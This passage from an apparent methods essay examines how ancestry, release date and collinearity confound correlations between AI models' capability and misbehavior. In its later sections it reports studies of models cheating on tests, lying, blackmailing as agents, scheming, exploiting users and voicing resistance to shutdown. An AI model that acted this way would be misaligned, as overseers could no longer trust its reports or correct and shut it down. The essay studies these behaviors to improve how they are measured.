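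The method makes an assumption about the errors, which users often mistake for one about the raw scores. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, point out that ordinary regression requires independent errors, not independent data. Ordinary regression is therefore fine if capability runs strongly in families but the misbehavior that capability leaves unexplained does not. Finding that capability scores run in families doesn't show that the regression needs correcting. The right approach is to estimate λ for the residuals, in the same step as the slope.

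λ is hard to estimate from small samples. For the four invented models, the most probable value is 0, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 1. Real studies have more cases but can have the same problem. Boettiger (2010), in *Comparative evolution*, simulated data with a true λ of 0.6 on a tree of 23 lizard species to illustrate how a dataset can be too small to estimate λ precisely. The estimates still varied considerably on a tree with more than 300 species. Freckleton, Harvey and Pagel, who recommend estimating λ routinely, could neither confirm nor reject an effect of ancestry in 16% of their tests, mostly those with small trees.

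Detecting that ancestry matters is easier than measuring how much. *Community Phylogenetics* reports that Freckleton and colleagues, in simulations with only 20 species, detected an effect of ancestry more than 90% of the time. Suppose again that we have 40 AI models, five from each of eight developers, and that the true similarity of residuals within developers is 0.6. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 0.9. The interval excludes zero, but at its low end a developer's five models carry more information than two independent models, and at its high end they carry hardly more than one. Because the estimate is so uncertain, it is better to report the slope at several values of λ than only at the best estimate.

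### Building the matrix for AI models

Biologists usually get their trees from DNA. An analyst of AI models can get $C$ from at least three sources, each prone to different errors.

| Source | Captures | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Documented descent | Which checkpoint each model started from | Misses undisclosed parents and teachers |
| Distance between weights | Fine-tunes, even undocumented ones | Needs open weights, and treats a distilled student as unrelated to its teacher |
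| Similarity of outputs | Shared data and distillation, including in closed models | Confuses relatedness with similar capability |

Documented descent can handle a case that is rare in biology, where the ancestor is in the sample alongside its descendants. If a developer trains model 2 from model 1 and model 3 from model 2, and each step has length 1, the matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

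Independent contrasts are then simply the change from model 1 to model 2 and the change from model 2 to model 3.

Knowing which models descend from which does not determine the branch lengths, though. Felsenstein's lengths measure the expected variance of change, not time, and the obvious substitutes for AI models are poor. If length is measured in training tokens, for example, two models that differ only in post-training share almost their entire history, yet most of their conduct may come from post-training. A matrix based on tokens would treat them as near copies, making any difference in their behavior look very improbable. Estimating λ partly corrects this, because a low λ has the effect of lengthening each model's own branch.

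Output similarity avoids the need for branch lengths, because the similarity score from PhyloLM, which compares how models continue a text, can serve directly as the entries of $C$. Ritch's median distances convert to a similarity of 0.78 for fine-tunes, 0.46 for separately trained models from one developer and 0.31 for models from different developers. The 0.31 shared by all pairs does not affect the slope, because the intercept absorbs it. Removing it and rescaling leaves a similarity of about 0.7 for fine-tunes and (0.46 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31), or about 0.2, for separately trained models from one developer, which a matrix based on weights would set to zero.

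However, correcting for ancestry using output similarity can be circular. Felsenstein warns that when the traits under study are also the only evidence for the tree, an analyst can infer the tree or the correlation but probably not both. Since output similarity partly reflects capability, correcting for it could remove some of the effect the analyst wants to measure. Measuring similarity on text that has little to do with either benchmark reduces this risk.

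Some biologists have no clean tree either. For genetic elements that move between bacteria, researchers use similarity scores or the family tree of the host, as Dewar, Belcher and West explain in *A phylogenetic approach to comparative genomics*. They describe the results as tentative, since nobody knows how well similarity scores reflect evolutionary history, and suggest trying several methods. They also reject averaging by genus or family, because genera and families are not independent of one another, and taking equal numbers from each group, which reduces overrepresentation but doesn't remove the relatedness. An analyst of AI models could fit the regression with each of the three matrices and report how much the slope changes.

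### When one old event looks like many

Independent contrasts do not necessarily solve the problem that Felsenstein used to introduce them. If each of the eight models in the two families has its own branch of length 1 and shares a longer branch with the rest of its family, the result depends on the length of the shared branch.

| Share of each model's history common to its family | Correlation between contrasts | Significant at 5%? |
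|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | Yes |
| 90% | 0.79 | Yes |
| 99% | 0.27 | No |

At 90%, the six capability contrasts within families have a typical size of 1.2, while the one between families has a size of 7 and produces the entire correlation. The correction removes the false result only if the common branch is long enough to make such a large jump unsurprising.

Uyeda and colleagues showed this with simulations. They let two unrelated traits drift along a tree with two large groups, then made both traits jump by unrelated amounts at the base of one group. Larger jumps sharply increased the share of simulated datasets with a significant relationship between the contrasts. Estimating λ does not help, because it only chooses a point between ordinary regression and full correction, and a single jump can produce a spurious relationship under both.

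Maddison and FitzJohn had found the same weakness in 2015 in tests for yes-or-no traits. Mammals produce milk and have distinctive middle ear bones, and both traits probably arose once, on the same branch. A standard test nevertheless finds strong evidence that they evolved together. Boyko and Beaulieu write in a later response, *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, that the test almost always gives this result when a single event in the distant past could explain the data.

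Uyeda and colleagues worked out why. Suppose both traits arise on a branch of length $t$, in a tree whose branches have total length $T$. The probability that two independent traits both land on that branch is $(t/T)^2$. If one trait always brings the other, it is $t/T$. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio:

$$D = 2\ln\frac{T}{t}$$

For a tree with 20 equal branches, $D$ is 6.0, and with 40 it is 7.4. Adding species makes the evidence look stronger, even though neither trait has changed again. Suppose one AI company's first reasoning model is also its first to fake test results, and every later model in that lineage does both. Each new release, from this company or any other, would make the link look stronger.

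The test assumes that researchers chose the two traits without knowing where they occur. On that assumption, it is remarkable that the traits appeared together and that neither ever appeared or disappeared on its own. But researchers usually do know where the traits occur. If they notice that one model family is both unusually capable and unusually dishonest, and then test for a correlation, the coincidence is no longer surprising, because they knew about it when they chose the traits.

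Uyeda and colleagues propose fitting a rival explanation, in which one-off jumps occurred somewhere on the evolutionary tree, and checking how much support remains for the original hypothesis. They tried this on a study of muscle fibers in 22 lizard species, which had concluded that the fibers evolved to suit the way each species escapes predators. Much of the evidence came from horned lizards, which differ from the rest in many ways. After allowing for a separate jump in the horned lizards' ancestor, the researchers still found support for the study's conclusion, but less than before.

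The simplest version for AI models is to add a variable that marks the unusual family. In the eight-model example, this reduces the slope from 0.66 to zero. Plotting the contrasts also helps, because a single point far from the others is easy to see, and it takes only a few minutes.

### When the correction removes a real effect

Some ecologists think the correction can remove too much. Westoby, Yates and colleagues (2023), in *Phylogenetically conservative trait correlation*, argue that a correlation between traits can follow the family tree and still have a cause that operates today. Plants with large seeds tend to grow tall, perhaps because seedlings of tall species face a longer struggle before they reproduce. A lineage that succeeds with this combination tends to spread into places where it works, so its descendants keep both traits. Ancestry and present usefulness are then parts of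 the same explanation, so correcting for ancestry also removes much of the effect of present usefulness.

They simulated 400 datasets of 200 species each, varying how much of the correlation between two traits followed the evolutionary tree. When all of it did, full phylogenetic correction would probably show no relationship. They consider this a false negative if differences between the major groups matter for ecology.

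The same could be true of AI models. If one company adopted a kind of training that raises both capability and cheating, and built all its later models on the resulting one, a phylogenetic regression would count that real effect as one divergence among many and might not detect it.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Westoby and colleagues say that ordinary regression measures a pattern across today's species, while full phylogenetic regression measures whether changes in one trait went along with changes in the other. A company choosing among today's models needs to know the pattern across those models, so ordinary regression suits its purpose. Full phylogenetic regression comes closer to measuring what happens when capability rises, though it can still leave in confounders that don't follow the family tree.

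They recommend a statistical model that treats both traits as outcomes and splits their correlation into a part that follows the tree and a part that does not. Correlational data cannot show whether the first part comes from history or from a continuing cause, so the method does not separate the two. For AI models, this would be more informative than a single corrected slope, but it requires estimating more quantities from the same few dozen models.

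In biology, the choice between ordinary and phylogenetic regression often matters less than you might expect from the argument about it. Westoby and colleagues note that the two commonly give similar slopes. *A Guided Tour of Phylogenetic Comparative Methods for Studying Trait Evolution* (Cornwallis and Griffin, 2024) emphasizes the differences. Across 566 relationships from 65 studies, treating species as independent gave stronger relationships and lower p-values. Both reviews cite the same 2006 study, and both can be right if the correction usually weakens a relationship without eliminating it.

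### Distillation and deliberate steering

A species normally descends from one parent species, but a distilled model inherits from both its own base model and its teacher. Suppose the distilled model's behavior is 70% determined by its base model and 30% by its teacher, and that these two are unrelated and each have variance 1. The distilled model then has a covariance of 0.7 with its base model and 0.3 with its teacher, while the base model and teacher have a covariance of 0 with each other. No tree can produce these covariances, because the two smallest shared lengths among any three models on a tree are always equal, and here they would be 0.3 and 0.

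This rules out independent contrasts, which need a tree. Phylogenetic regression needs only a valid covariance matrix, so an analyst can enter 0.7, 0.3 and 0 directly. The percentages are hard to know and probably vary with the teacher and the behavior, so the analyst would have to try several values.

Random drift is also a poor description of AI models, because companies change them on purpose. Felsenstein had doubts about it even for animals. Selection can push a lineage in the same direction for a long time, and a change in weather or predators can push many lineages in the same direction at once. AI developers compete on the same benchmarks and hear about the same embarrassing failures, so models in separate lineages may well change together, even though the tree-based correction treats those changes as independent.

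Biologists have an alternative in the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which adds a pull toward a target to the random steps. If all models are pulled toward the same target with strength α, and $d$ is the total branch length separating two models, the long-run correlation between them is

$$e^{-\alpha d}$$

Suppose a developer's corrections remove half of any inherited deviation at each release. Two models that are each two releases from their common ancestor are separated by four releases, so their expected correlation is $0.5^4$, or about 0.06, and ancestry that old would hardly matter. But if each company corrects its models toward its own target, they will stay alike however often it retrains them, and an indicator variable for the company will describe them better than a family tree does.

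Dewar and colleagues would still use a phylogeny for traits that change fast. They argue that relatives are alike in many unmeasured ways that could influence the trait, and that the tree is a rough proxy for all of them. This argument applies well to AI models, where the unmeasured influences include most of the training recipe.

### Galton's problem in languages and nations

Anthropologists encountered this problem before biologists did. In the 1880s Edward Tylor presented correlations between customs across several hundred societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of those societies had developed their customs independently. Researchers still call this Galton's problem. Societies can resemble one another because they share ancestors or borrow from their neighbors, much as AI models can share a base model or be trained on one another's outputs.

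In linguistics, Hay and Bauer reported in 2007 that languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, plots the two and finds what looks like a very strong relationship, but within each large region of the world the trends are weak and differ in direction. Languages with few speakers and languages with few sounds are both concentrated in the Americas and in Australia and Oceania, so most of the correlation comes from differences between continents. Jäger agrees with a 2012 reanalysis by Moran, McCloy and Wright that the association is a statistical artifact.

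Large databases make such findings easy to produce. Jäger also describes a paper in which Roberts and Winters collected absurd examples as a warning. Their examples include a link between how a language inflects its verbs and whether its speakers take siestas, and another between acacia trees and languages that use pitch to distinguish words.

Research that compares countries has the same weakness. In 2023, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson reanalyzed twelve published cross-national correlations, using matrices of geographic and linguistic closeness much like $C$. Half became compatible with no association once they did this. Their result is a useful benchmark for plots of AI models, which have fewer cases than most cross-national studies.

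### A rough phylogenetic regression of real scores

Nobody appears to have published a phylogenetic regression of misbehavior on capability across AI models. A crude one is possible with Wang and colleagues' GPQA and AgentHarm scores for 18 models from eight developers. Its tree has only one level, with models from the same developer equally related and models from different developers unrelated, so the method is equivalent to a regression with a random intercept for each developer.

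| λ | Slope (points of safety per point of GPQA) |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary regression) | 0.23 |
| 0.4 (most probable value) | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 |
| Approaching 1 (developer fixed effects) | 0.41 |

The correction makes the relationship slightly stronger here, so ignoring ancestry does not always exaggerate a slope. The 95% interval for λ runs from 0 to about 0.8, so we cannot tell from these 18 models whether a developer's models resemble each other at all after accounting for capability. This uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion. The interval for the slope is −0.49 to 1.04 at the most probable λ, and changing λ moves the estimate by far less than the width of that interval.

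A better tree would separate the models within each company. The evidence for the upward slope is weaker than it looks if several of the six OpenAI models behind it started from the same weights, and stronger if OpenAI trained them separately. Outsiders could settle this with a short list of which models share a starting checkpoint, but companies seldom publish one.

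## Separating capability from release date

Models that share no weights, teacher or developer can still share a release year. Newer models are usually more capable, and misbehavior scores have also changed over time. A plot that mixes old and new models will therefore often show a correlation between capability and misbehavior, even if capability has no effect on behavior.

### Why trends correlate

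In 1926 the British statistician Udny Yule gave the best-known example of this problem. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages in England and Wales that took place in the Church of England fell, and so did the death rate. The two had a correlation of 0.95, although nobody thinks church weddings cause deaths. Yule objected to calling time itself the cause, because the date only stands in for other things that changed over the period.

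If capability and misbehavior both depend on date and have nothing else in common, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with date:

$$r_{xy} = r_{xt}\,r_{yt}$$

Suppose capability has a correlation of 0.9 with release date, misbehavior has a correlation of −0.7 with release date, and capability and misbehavior are related only through release date. Their correlation with each other is then 0.9 × −0.7 = −0.63. With 40 models, the 95% confidence interval from Fisher's transformation runs from −0.79 to −0.40, which excludes zero even though capability has no effect on misbehavior.

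Two series can also correlate by accident when neither has a steady trend. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated series, 50 steps long, in which each value was the previous one plus a random amount. A standard test at the 5% level found a significant relationship in about three quarters of the pairs. The test assumes that the errors in different observations are independent, but in these series each random change carries over into every later value. Longer series produce more false positives. Measurements of a developer's successive models can correlate by accident in the same way if each new training recipe starts from the last one.

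The length of the period matters too. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more with each other. Its example is a measure from METR, a research organization, of how long a task AI models can complete. The scored models run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

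The same thing happens when one of the two measures is misbehavior. Suppose capability and misbehavior are unrelated among models released in the same year, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points within that year. From one year to the next, average capability rises by 20 points and average misbehavior falls by 5. The correlation is zero within a single year, but −0.17 when models from two years are pooled, −0.45 with four years and −0.62 with six. Adding older models to get a larger sample would therefore strengthen this misleading correlation.

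### What else changed over the years

Calendar time was König and colleagues' leading example of confounding, and for a misbehavior plot at least four things changed along with capability.

| What changed | Likely effect on capability scores | Likely effect on misbehavior scores |
|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | Higher | Higher if graders reward cheating |
| More safety training | Small | Lower |
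| More text about AI in the training data | Small | Could go either way |
| More practice on benchmark-like tasks | Higher | Small |

The third change is that researchers publish their test scenarios and other people discuss them online. One well-known scenario from Apollo Research put a model in the role of a stock trader with an illegal tip. The training data of later models may include both the scenario and commentary on the right choice, so those models could score well because they recognize the story. News reports and fiction about scheming AIs also enter the training data, and they might have the opposite effect.

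The fourth change affects the capability axis. Developers who know that customers look at scores on multiple-choice exams include more material of that kind in training. This is called training on the test task, and it is legitimate, unlike training on leaked answers. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reports that newer models beat older ones that had used the same amount of computing power, but that this advantage largely disappeared when every model was fine-tuned on the same task-relevant data before testing. The models in the study are now old, but part of the distance between an old model and a new one on a scatter plot's capability axis may still reflect training on the test task.

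### Decision theory and Claude

Some of the strongest correlations between capability and a disposition come from a 2026 analysis of models' views on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. These correlations raise the same statistical problem as correlations with misbehavior, although the views themselves are not misbehavior, since philosophers disagree about the right answer.

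In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. The problem matters for AI models because a model may have to deal with copies of itself, and its own choice predicts theirs.

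DTBench, from Redwood Research, tests models on decision theory problems. According to Epoch AI, 407 of its questions have objectively correct answers and measure capability, and another 130 measure attitudes, such as whether a model would take one box or two. The table shows how strongly rejection of causal decision theory correlates with three other quantities. TextArena is a set of competitive text games.

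| Models | DTBench capability | TextArena score | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 (flagship models only) |
| OpenAI | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| All developers | 0.80 | | |
| All except Anthropic | 0.78 | | |

For Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts attitudes toward decision theory as well as capability scores do. The correlations are much lower for OpenAI's models, which weakens the case that capability alone moves models away from causal decision theory. If it did, similar capability gains should produce similar shifts at both companies, unless OpenAI's training counteracted the effect.

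Commentators have offered several explanations for the result. The simplest is that more capable models understand the arguments better and find those against causal decision theory more convincing. Another is that all models lean toward evidential decision theory and the capable ones are just better at working out what it recommends. But a model's overall capability still predicted its answers to attitude questions about a scenario after researchers accounted for how well it had answered capability questions about the same scenario, which counts against the second explanation.

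Other explanations don't involve capability. Anthropic may have trained successive models on more text from LessWrong, a forum where many users reject causal decision theory, or on text that the forum influenced. Claude might also be giving the answer it expects someone else to favor. On a separate set of philosophy questions, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes under the ordinary prompt but only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

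Other developers may also have distilled Claude by training their newer models on its outputs. Anthropic's influence would then remain in the data even without its own models, which would explain why leaving Anthropic out lowers the correlation only from 0.80 to 0.78. The small drop therefore doesn't rule out Anthropic as the source of the overall pattern.

Reinforcement learning with several interacting models is another candidate, and there is some experimental evidence on it. Researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself. A player who cooperated lost one point and gave the other player two. The training reinforced attempts that scored above their group's average. Cooperating could never put an attempt above that average and defecting could never put it below, so the model learned to defect. Afterwards, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal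 decision theory is the correct theory.

This result is the opposite of the trend across models, so this exact kind of training can't explain that trend. But the experiment shows that training can change a model's attitude while its release date stays the same.

The remaining explanations make different predictions. If LessWrong text is the cause, Anthropic's newer models should already lean away from causal decision theory after pretraining. If distillation is the cause, models that learned from Claude should lean further away from it than equally capable models that didn't. Letting one model think for longer would be a cleaner way to vary capability alone, because it changes neither the model's weights nor its release date. The researchers tried this with the most recent models, but extra effort hardly improved their DTBench scores, so the results were too noisy to interpret. The scores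 had little room to improve, as *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly.

### When capability and date are almost the same variable

An obvious response is to adjust for release date with a partial correlation or a regression. This works poorly when capability and date are nearly interchangeable, a problem that statisticians call collinearity. The variance inflation factor measures how bad it is:

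$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1-r_{xt}^2} = \frac{1}{1-0.97^2} \approx 17$$

If capability and release date have a correlation of 0.97, the variance of capability's estimated slope is 17 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so the confidence interval is about four times as wide. An analyst with 20 models would need about 340 to recover the lost precision.

The adjusted estimate is also very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Suppose capability has a correlation of 0.80 with some behavior and 0.97 with release date. The table shows how the partial correlation between capability and the behavior, controlling for release date, changes with the correlation between release date and the behavior.

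| Correlation of date with behavior | Partial correlation of capability with behavior |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.85 | −0.19 |

Raising one correlation from 0.75 to 0.80 makes a substantial relationship weak, and raising it to 0.85 reverses the relationship's sign. Sampling error can easily produce differences this large. With 40 independent models, the 95% interval around the partial correlation of 0.16 runs from −0.16 to 0.46.

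Collinearity also makes the variable with less measurement error look more important. Release dates are exact, while capability scores are noisy. Suppose that only capability affects the behavior, with a true correlation of 0.80, and that the capability score has a reliability of 0.9. The score's correlation with the behavior is then 0.76, while that of date, which is collinear with capability, is 0.78. After adjusting each for the other, the partial correlation is 0.30 for date and 0.18 for capability, so an analyst would probably conclude that date matters more. Measurement error is therefore one possible reason why a study might find that date predicts behavior better than capability does.

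Capability and release date are correlated partly because of how analysts choose models. Cooper and colleagues found that scores on their index of conceptual reasoning have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Each point on their chart is a laboratory's most capable model at the time of its release. That is a sensible way to show progress, but in such a sample capability rises almost in step with release date. Adding the small, cheap models that companies release alongside their flagships weakens the correlation, because these models are new but not among the most capable.

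### Studies that measured release date

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) used a sample in which model size and release date were easy to separate. The study tested 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, on thousands of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. It measured how far each model's priorities were from those of people who had answered similar dilemmas in a large online survey. This distance fell by about 20% with a tenfold increase in model size.

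Adding release date to the regression did not improve the fit ($p = 0.76$). Correlation between size and date does not explain this null result, because the regression could separate their effects. The standard error of the size effect was 0.014 both before and after Takemoto added date, whereas a correlation of 0.97 between size and date would have raised it to nearly 0.06. The 95% interval for the date effect ranges from models getting about 8% closer to human judgments each year to getting about 14% further away. That excludes a yearly improvement as large as the one from a tenfold increase in size.

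The result counts against the idea that capability itself brings models closer to human judgments, because newer models are generally more capable than older ones of the same size and so should have been closer too. Takemoto urges caution because 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a gradual change to show. The 75 configurations also include the same models with extended reasoning on and off, so there were fewer than 75 independent models.

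The same group later reached a different conclusion about release date. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 models in control of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of their responses. Among models with public weights, size and release date were the main predictors of safety.

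The two results are compatible if date matters mostly for behavior that developers deliberately train. Developers work hard to make models refuse harmful requests, and each year's models benefit. Takemoto chose the car dilemmas partly because developers were less likely to have targeted them. On this reading, a date effect is a sign of safety training, and confounding by date should be worst for the behaviors that companies care about most.

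Release date also predicted behavior better than size did in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 15 percentage points less likely than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue a record of misaligned actions, and more likely to say unprompted that the earlier actions had been wrong (38% compared with 17%).

But Anthropic released these two models about two weeks apart. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, avoided continuing the actions about 58% of the time. Haiku 4.5, released 19 months later, did so 33 percentage points more often, an improvement of less than two points a month. At that rate, two weeks would account for about one point of the 15-point gap, so the gap more likely reflects some difference in how Anthropic trained the two models than a trend over time. The comparison is still good evidence that a larger model isn't always better behaved.

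The researchers list four possible reasons why newer models do better on this test. The models may be more inclined to return to good behavior, which is what the test is meant to measure. They may also be better at recognizing that the earlier actions were wrong, that someone else wrote them, or that the situation is a test. The last three are skills, so even a perfect adjustment for release date would not show whether the models' inclinations had changed.

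### Claims that newer models behave better

People who work at AI companies have described a trend toward better conduct. According to *The State of AI Safety in Four Fake Graphs* (2026), for example, models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. This may well be true of recent models, but as evidence about the effect of capability it has the same weakness as Apollo Research's opposite finding, because both compare newer models with older ones.

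The apparent effect of capability on misbehavior depends heavily on the period studied, as Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, shows in his account of 2025 in *Alignment is not solved*. Early models with a lot of reinforcement learning behaved worse in several ways. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on test cases, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. But in Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September, was much better aligned than Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, from May, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. Capability rose throughout, so an analyst using only the early models would have concluded that it worsens behavior, while one using only the later models would have concluded the opposite.

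Leike credits the improvement to Anthropic's deliberate work to stop models from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, when acting as agents. Anthropic added demonstrations, reinforcement learning prompts and training data for the model that scores responses. The rate of these harmful actions fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onward. If he is right, capability and good conduct improved together because Anthropic was working on both.

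In OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six models on 596 prompts. Each prompt checks one clause of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

| Model | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72 |
| o3 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87 |

The Spearman correlation between release order and compliance is 0.75 across the six models, but only 0.11 without the two oldest, GPT-4o and o3. Most of the trend therefore comes from the difference between those two and the other four. The later changes, up two points for Instant and down two for Thinking, are small enough to be chance with 596 prompts.

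Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that some improvement was expected, because OpenAI had changed the document since it trained the older models. GPT-4o lost marks for breaking rules that may not have existed when OpenAI trained it. Guo and Wolfe believe the results also reflect real improvement, which is plausible, but we can't tell from the scores how much each factor contributed. GPT-5 Thinking, which got the highest score, was also the grader, and it may favor answers that resemble its own.

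More recent models don't always do better on alignment tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes it as the most capable model the company had trained, but slightly behind the earlier Claude Mythos Preview in tests of alignment. For the next version, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Risk ratings like this one shouldn't be plotted as misbehavior scores, because a developer can change them after learning something new about models in general.

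### Designs that separate capability from date

The easiest way to remove the effect of release date is to compare models that came out together, like the three sizes of GPT-4.1. In another such group, GPT-5 Thinking complied with OpenAI's document 7 percentage points more often than GPT-5 Instant, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 11 points. With many such groups, an analyst can use a regression that gives each release its own baseline, as fixed effects do for developers. This shows how conduct differs between stronger and weaker models of the same date, but not what happens when capability rises through new methods, which account for much of the progress from year to year. Even within a release, developers may train the stronger model differently.

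The reverse comparison holds capability fixed and lets release date vary. A small new model often matches a large old one on benchmarks. If the new one misbehaves less, something other than measured capability has changed. This comparison shows how large the confounding is, though not how capability affects misbehavior. If there is no difference between the matched models, mixing old and new models is less of a concern.

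A third approach, which follows from Granger and Newbold's work, is to compare changes instead of levels. The table shows five hypothetical models from one developer, released six months apart.

| Model | Capability | Misbehavior (%) | Change in capability | Change in misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | | |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 10 | −5 |
| 3 | 56 | 19 | 6 | −6 |
| 4 | 70 | 15 | 14 | −4 |
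| 5 | 76 | 9 | 6 | −6 |

Capability and misbehavior have a correlation of −0.98, so capability seems to improve conduct. But misbehavior fell least when capability rose most. The changes follow the line

$$\Delta y = -7.5 + 0.25\,\Delta x$$

exactly. Misbehavior was falling by 7.5 percentage points per release for reasons unrelated to capability, perhaps because of better safety training, while each extra point of capability raised it by 0.25. The line needs an intercept to capture the steady trend. Independent contrasts, which force the line through the origin, would miss it.

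Real data would be much messier. Each change contains the errors of two scores, so its error variance is twice that of a single score, and five models provide only four changes. The method also removes only a steady trend. If a developer adds safety training whenever capability jumps, the changes in capability and misbehavior will still be confounded.

The most informative design separates pretraining from post-training. Researchers take an old and a new pretrained model and apply the old and the new post-training separately to copies of each. The table shows invented misbehavior rates for the four combinations.

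| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old pretrained model | 20% | 10% |
| New pretrained model | 26% | 14% |

The public sees only the two released models, and the newer, more capable one looks better behaved, with a rate of 14% against 20% for the older one. The full table shows that the new pretrained model misbehaves more than the old one under either kind of post-training, by 6 points with one and 4 with the other, but the new post-training lowers the rate by more than that. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt used the same idea when they gave all their models the same fine-tuning before testing them.

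This design still can't show that capability made the new pretrained model behave worse. The new model also learned from newer text, which includes more writing about AI, and the old demonstrations may be a poor fit for a stronger model. Outside researchers can use this design only with models whose developers publish both the pretrained weights and the post-training data.

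## Changing capability within one lineage

Even after correcting for developer, ancestry and date, an analyst is still comparing models that companies trained for their own reasons. Researchers can get closer to a causal answer by changing capability themselves, or by comparing versions of one model that differ in capability but little else. The table lists five designs, roughly from weakest to strongest.

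| Design | What stays the same | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Several sizes from one family | Developer and most of the recipe | Architecture, and often post-training |
| Checkpoints of one model | Developer, architecture and early training | Amount and kind of later training |
| Reasoning budget in one model | The weights | Chances to notice a test |
| Same fine-tuning at several sizes | The added training | Earlier training and speed of learning |
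| Repeated runs with recipes the researchers assign | Everything except the assigned change and luck | Nothing systematic, but other lineages may respond differently |

### Several sizes from one family

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) tested seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The models were pretrained but not post-trained, so differences in safety training cannot explain the results. Each question had two possible answers, and Canale compared the probabilities each model gave them.

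The three behaviors changed differently with model size. Agreement with the user's stated view rose from 61% of answers in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. False answers to questions about common misconceptions fell from 53% to 12%. Risky answers to questions about topics like seeking power and accepting correction stayed between 37% and 48%, with no clear trend.

Skill probably explains part of the first two results. Larger models contain more factual knowledge, so they should give fewer false answers. They may also be better at predicting which answer a user with a given view would prefer. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 2,000 test items on agreement came from only 55 questions.

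The Qwen2.5 models also differ in depth, width and pretraining settings. Pythia, a set of 16 open models, comes closer to varying only size because every model was trained on the same data in the same order. But its largest model has only 12 billion parameters, and its smallest are too weak for many behavioral tests. Finished chat models are harder to compare because developers often adjust post-training for each size, as the K2 Team did.

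### Checkpoints of one model

With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research compared an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 with the released model on seven scheming tasks. When the prompt gave the model no goal, or stated one without emphasis, the released model schemed about half as often, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. It schemed less often than the early checkpoint on five tasks and more often on one. When the prompt said that nothing mattered except the goal, the released model schemed less often on four tasks and more often on three, and the overall difference was not significant.

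Later training evidently changed how often the model schemed when the prompt did not push it to. On a scatter plot of misbehavior against capability, the early checkpoint would have appeared about twice as high as the released one, perhaps at almost the same capability. But Apollo Research did not establish that capability stayed the same, and it did not know how Anthropic trained the model. The comparison shows that a developer can change the misbehavior rate within one model, but not what effect a change in capability would have.

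Testing that requires a series of checkpoints over which capability clearly rose. Researchers could take early, middle and late pretraining checkpoints from an open model, give each the same short post-training, and test them. The 380 checkpoints that the K2 Team released would be a good starting point. But later checkpoints can differ from earlier ones in both the kind and the amount of text they learned from, as the K2 Team's do.

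Comparing two checkpoints may also miss how behavior changes between them. During the first half of reinforcement learning in the life-coaching setting that Eshuijs and colleagues used, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights did not become more likely to exploit users who rewarded harmful advice. Exploitation then rose sharply, and the model ended up worse than two smaller ones.

### Longer reasoning with the same weights

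Researchers can also vary a model's reasoning budget, the amount it may write before answering, without changing its weights.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how they would feel about developers unplugging them in favor of a better assistant. As the reasoning budget grew, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For OpenAI's o3, the share of answers without a stated desire to survive rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71–72%.

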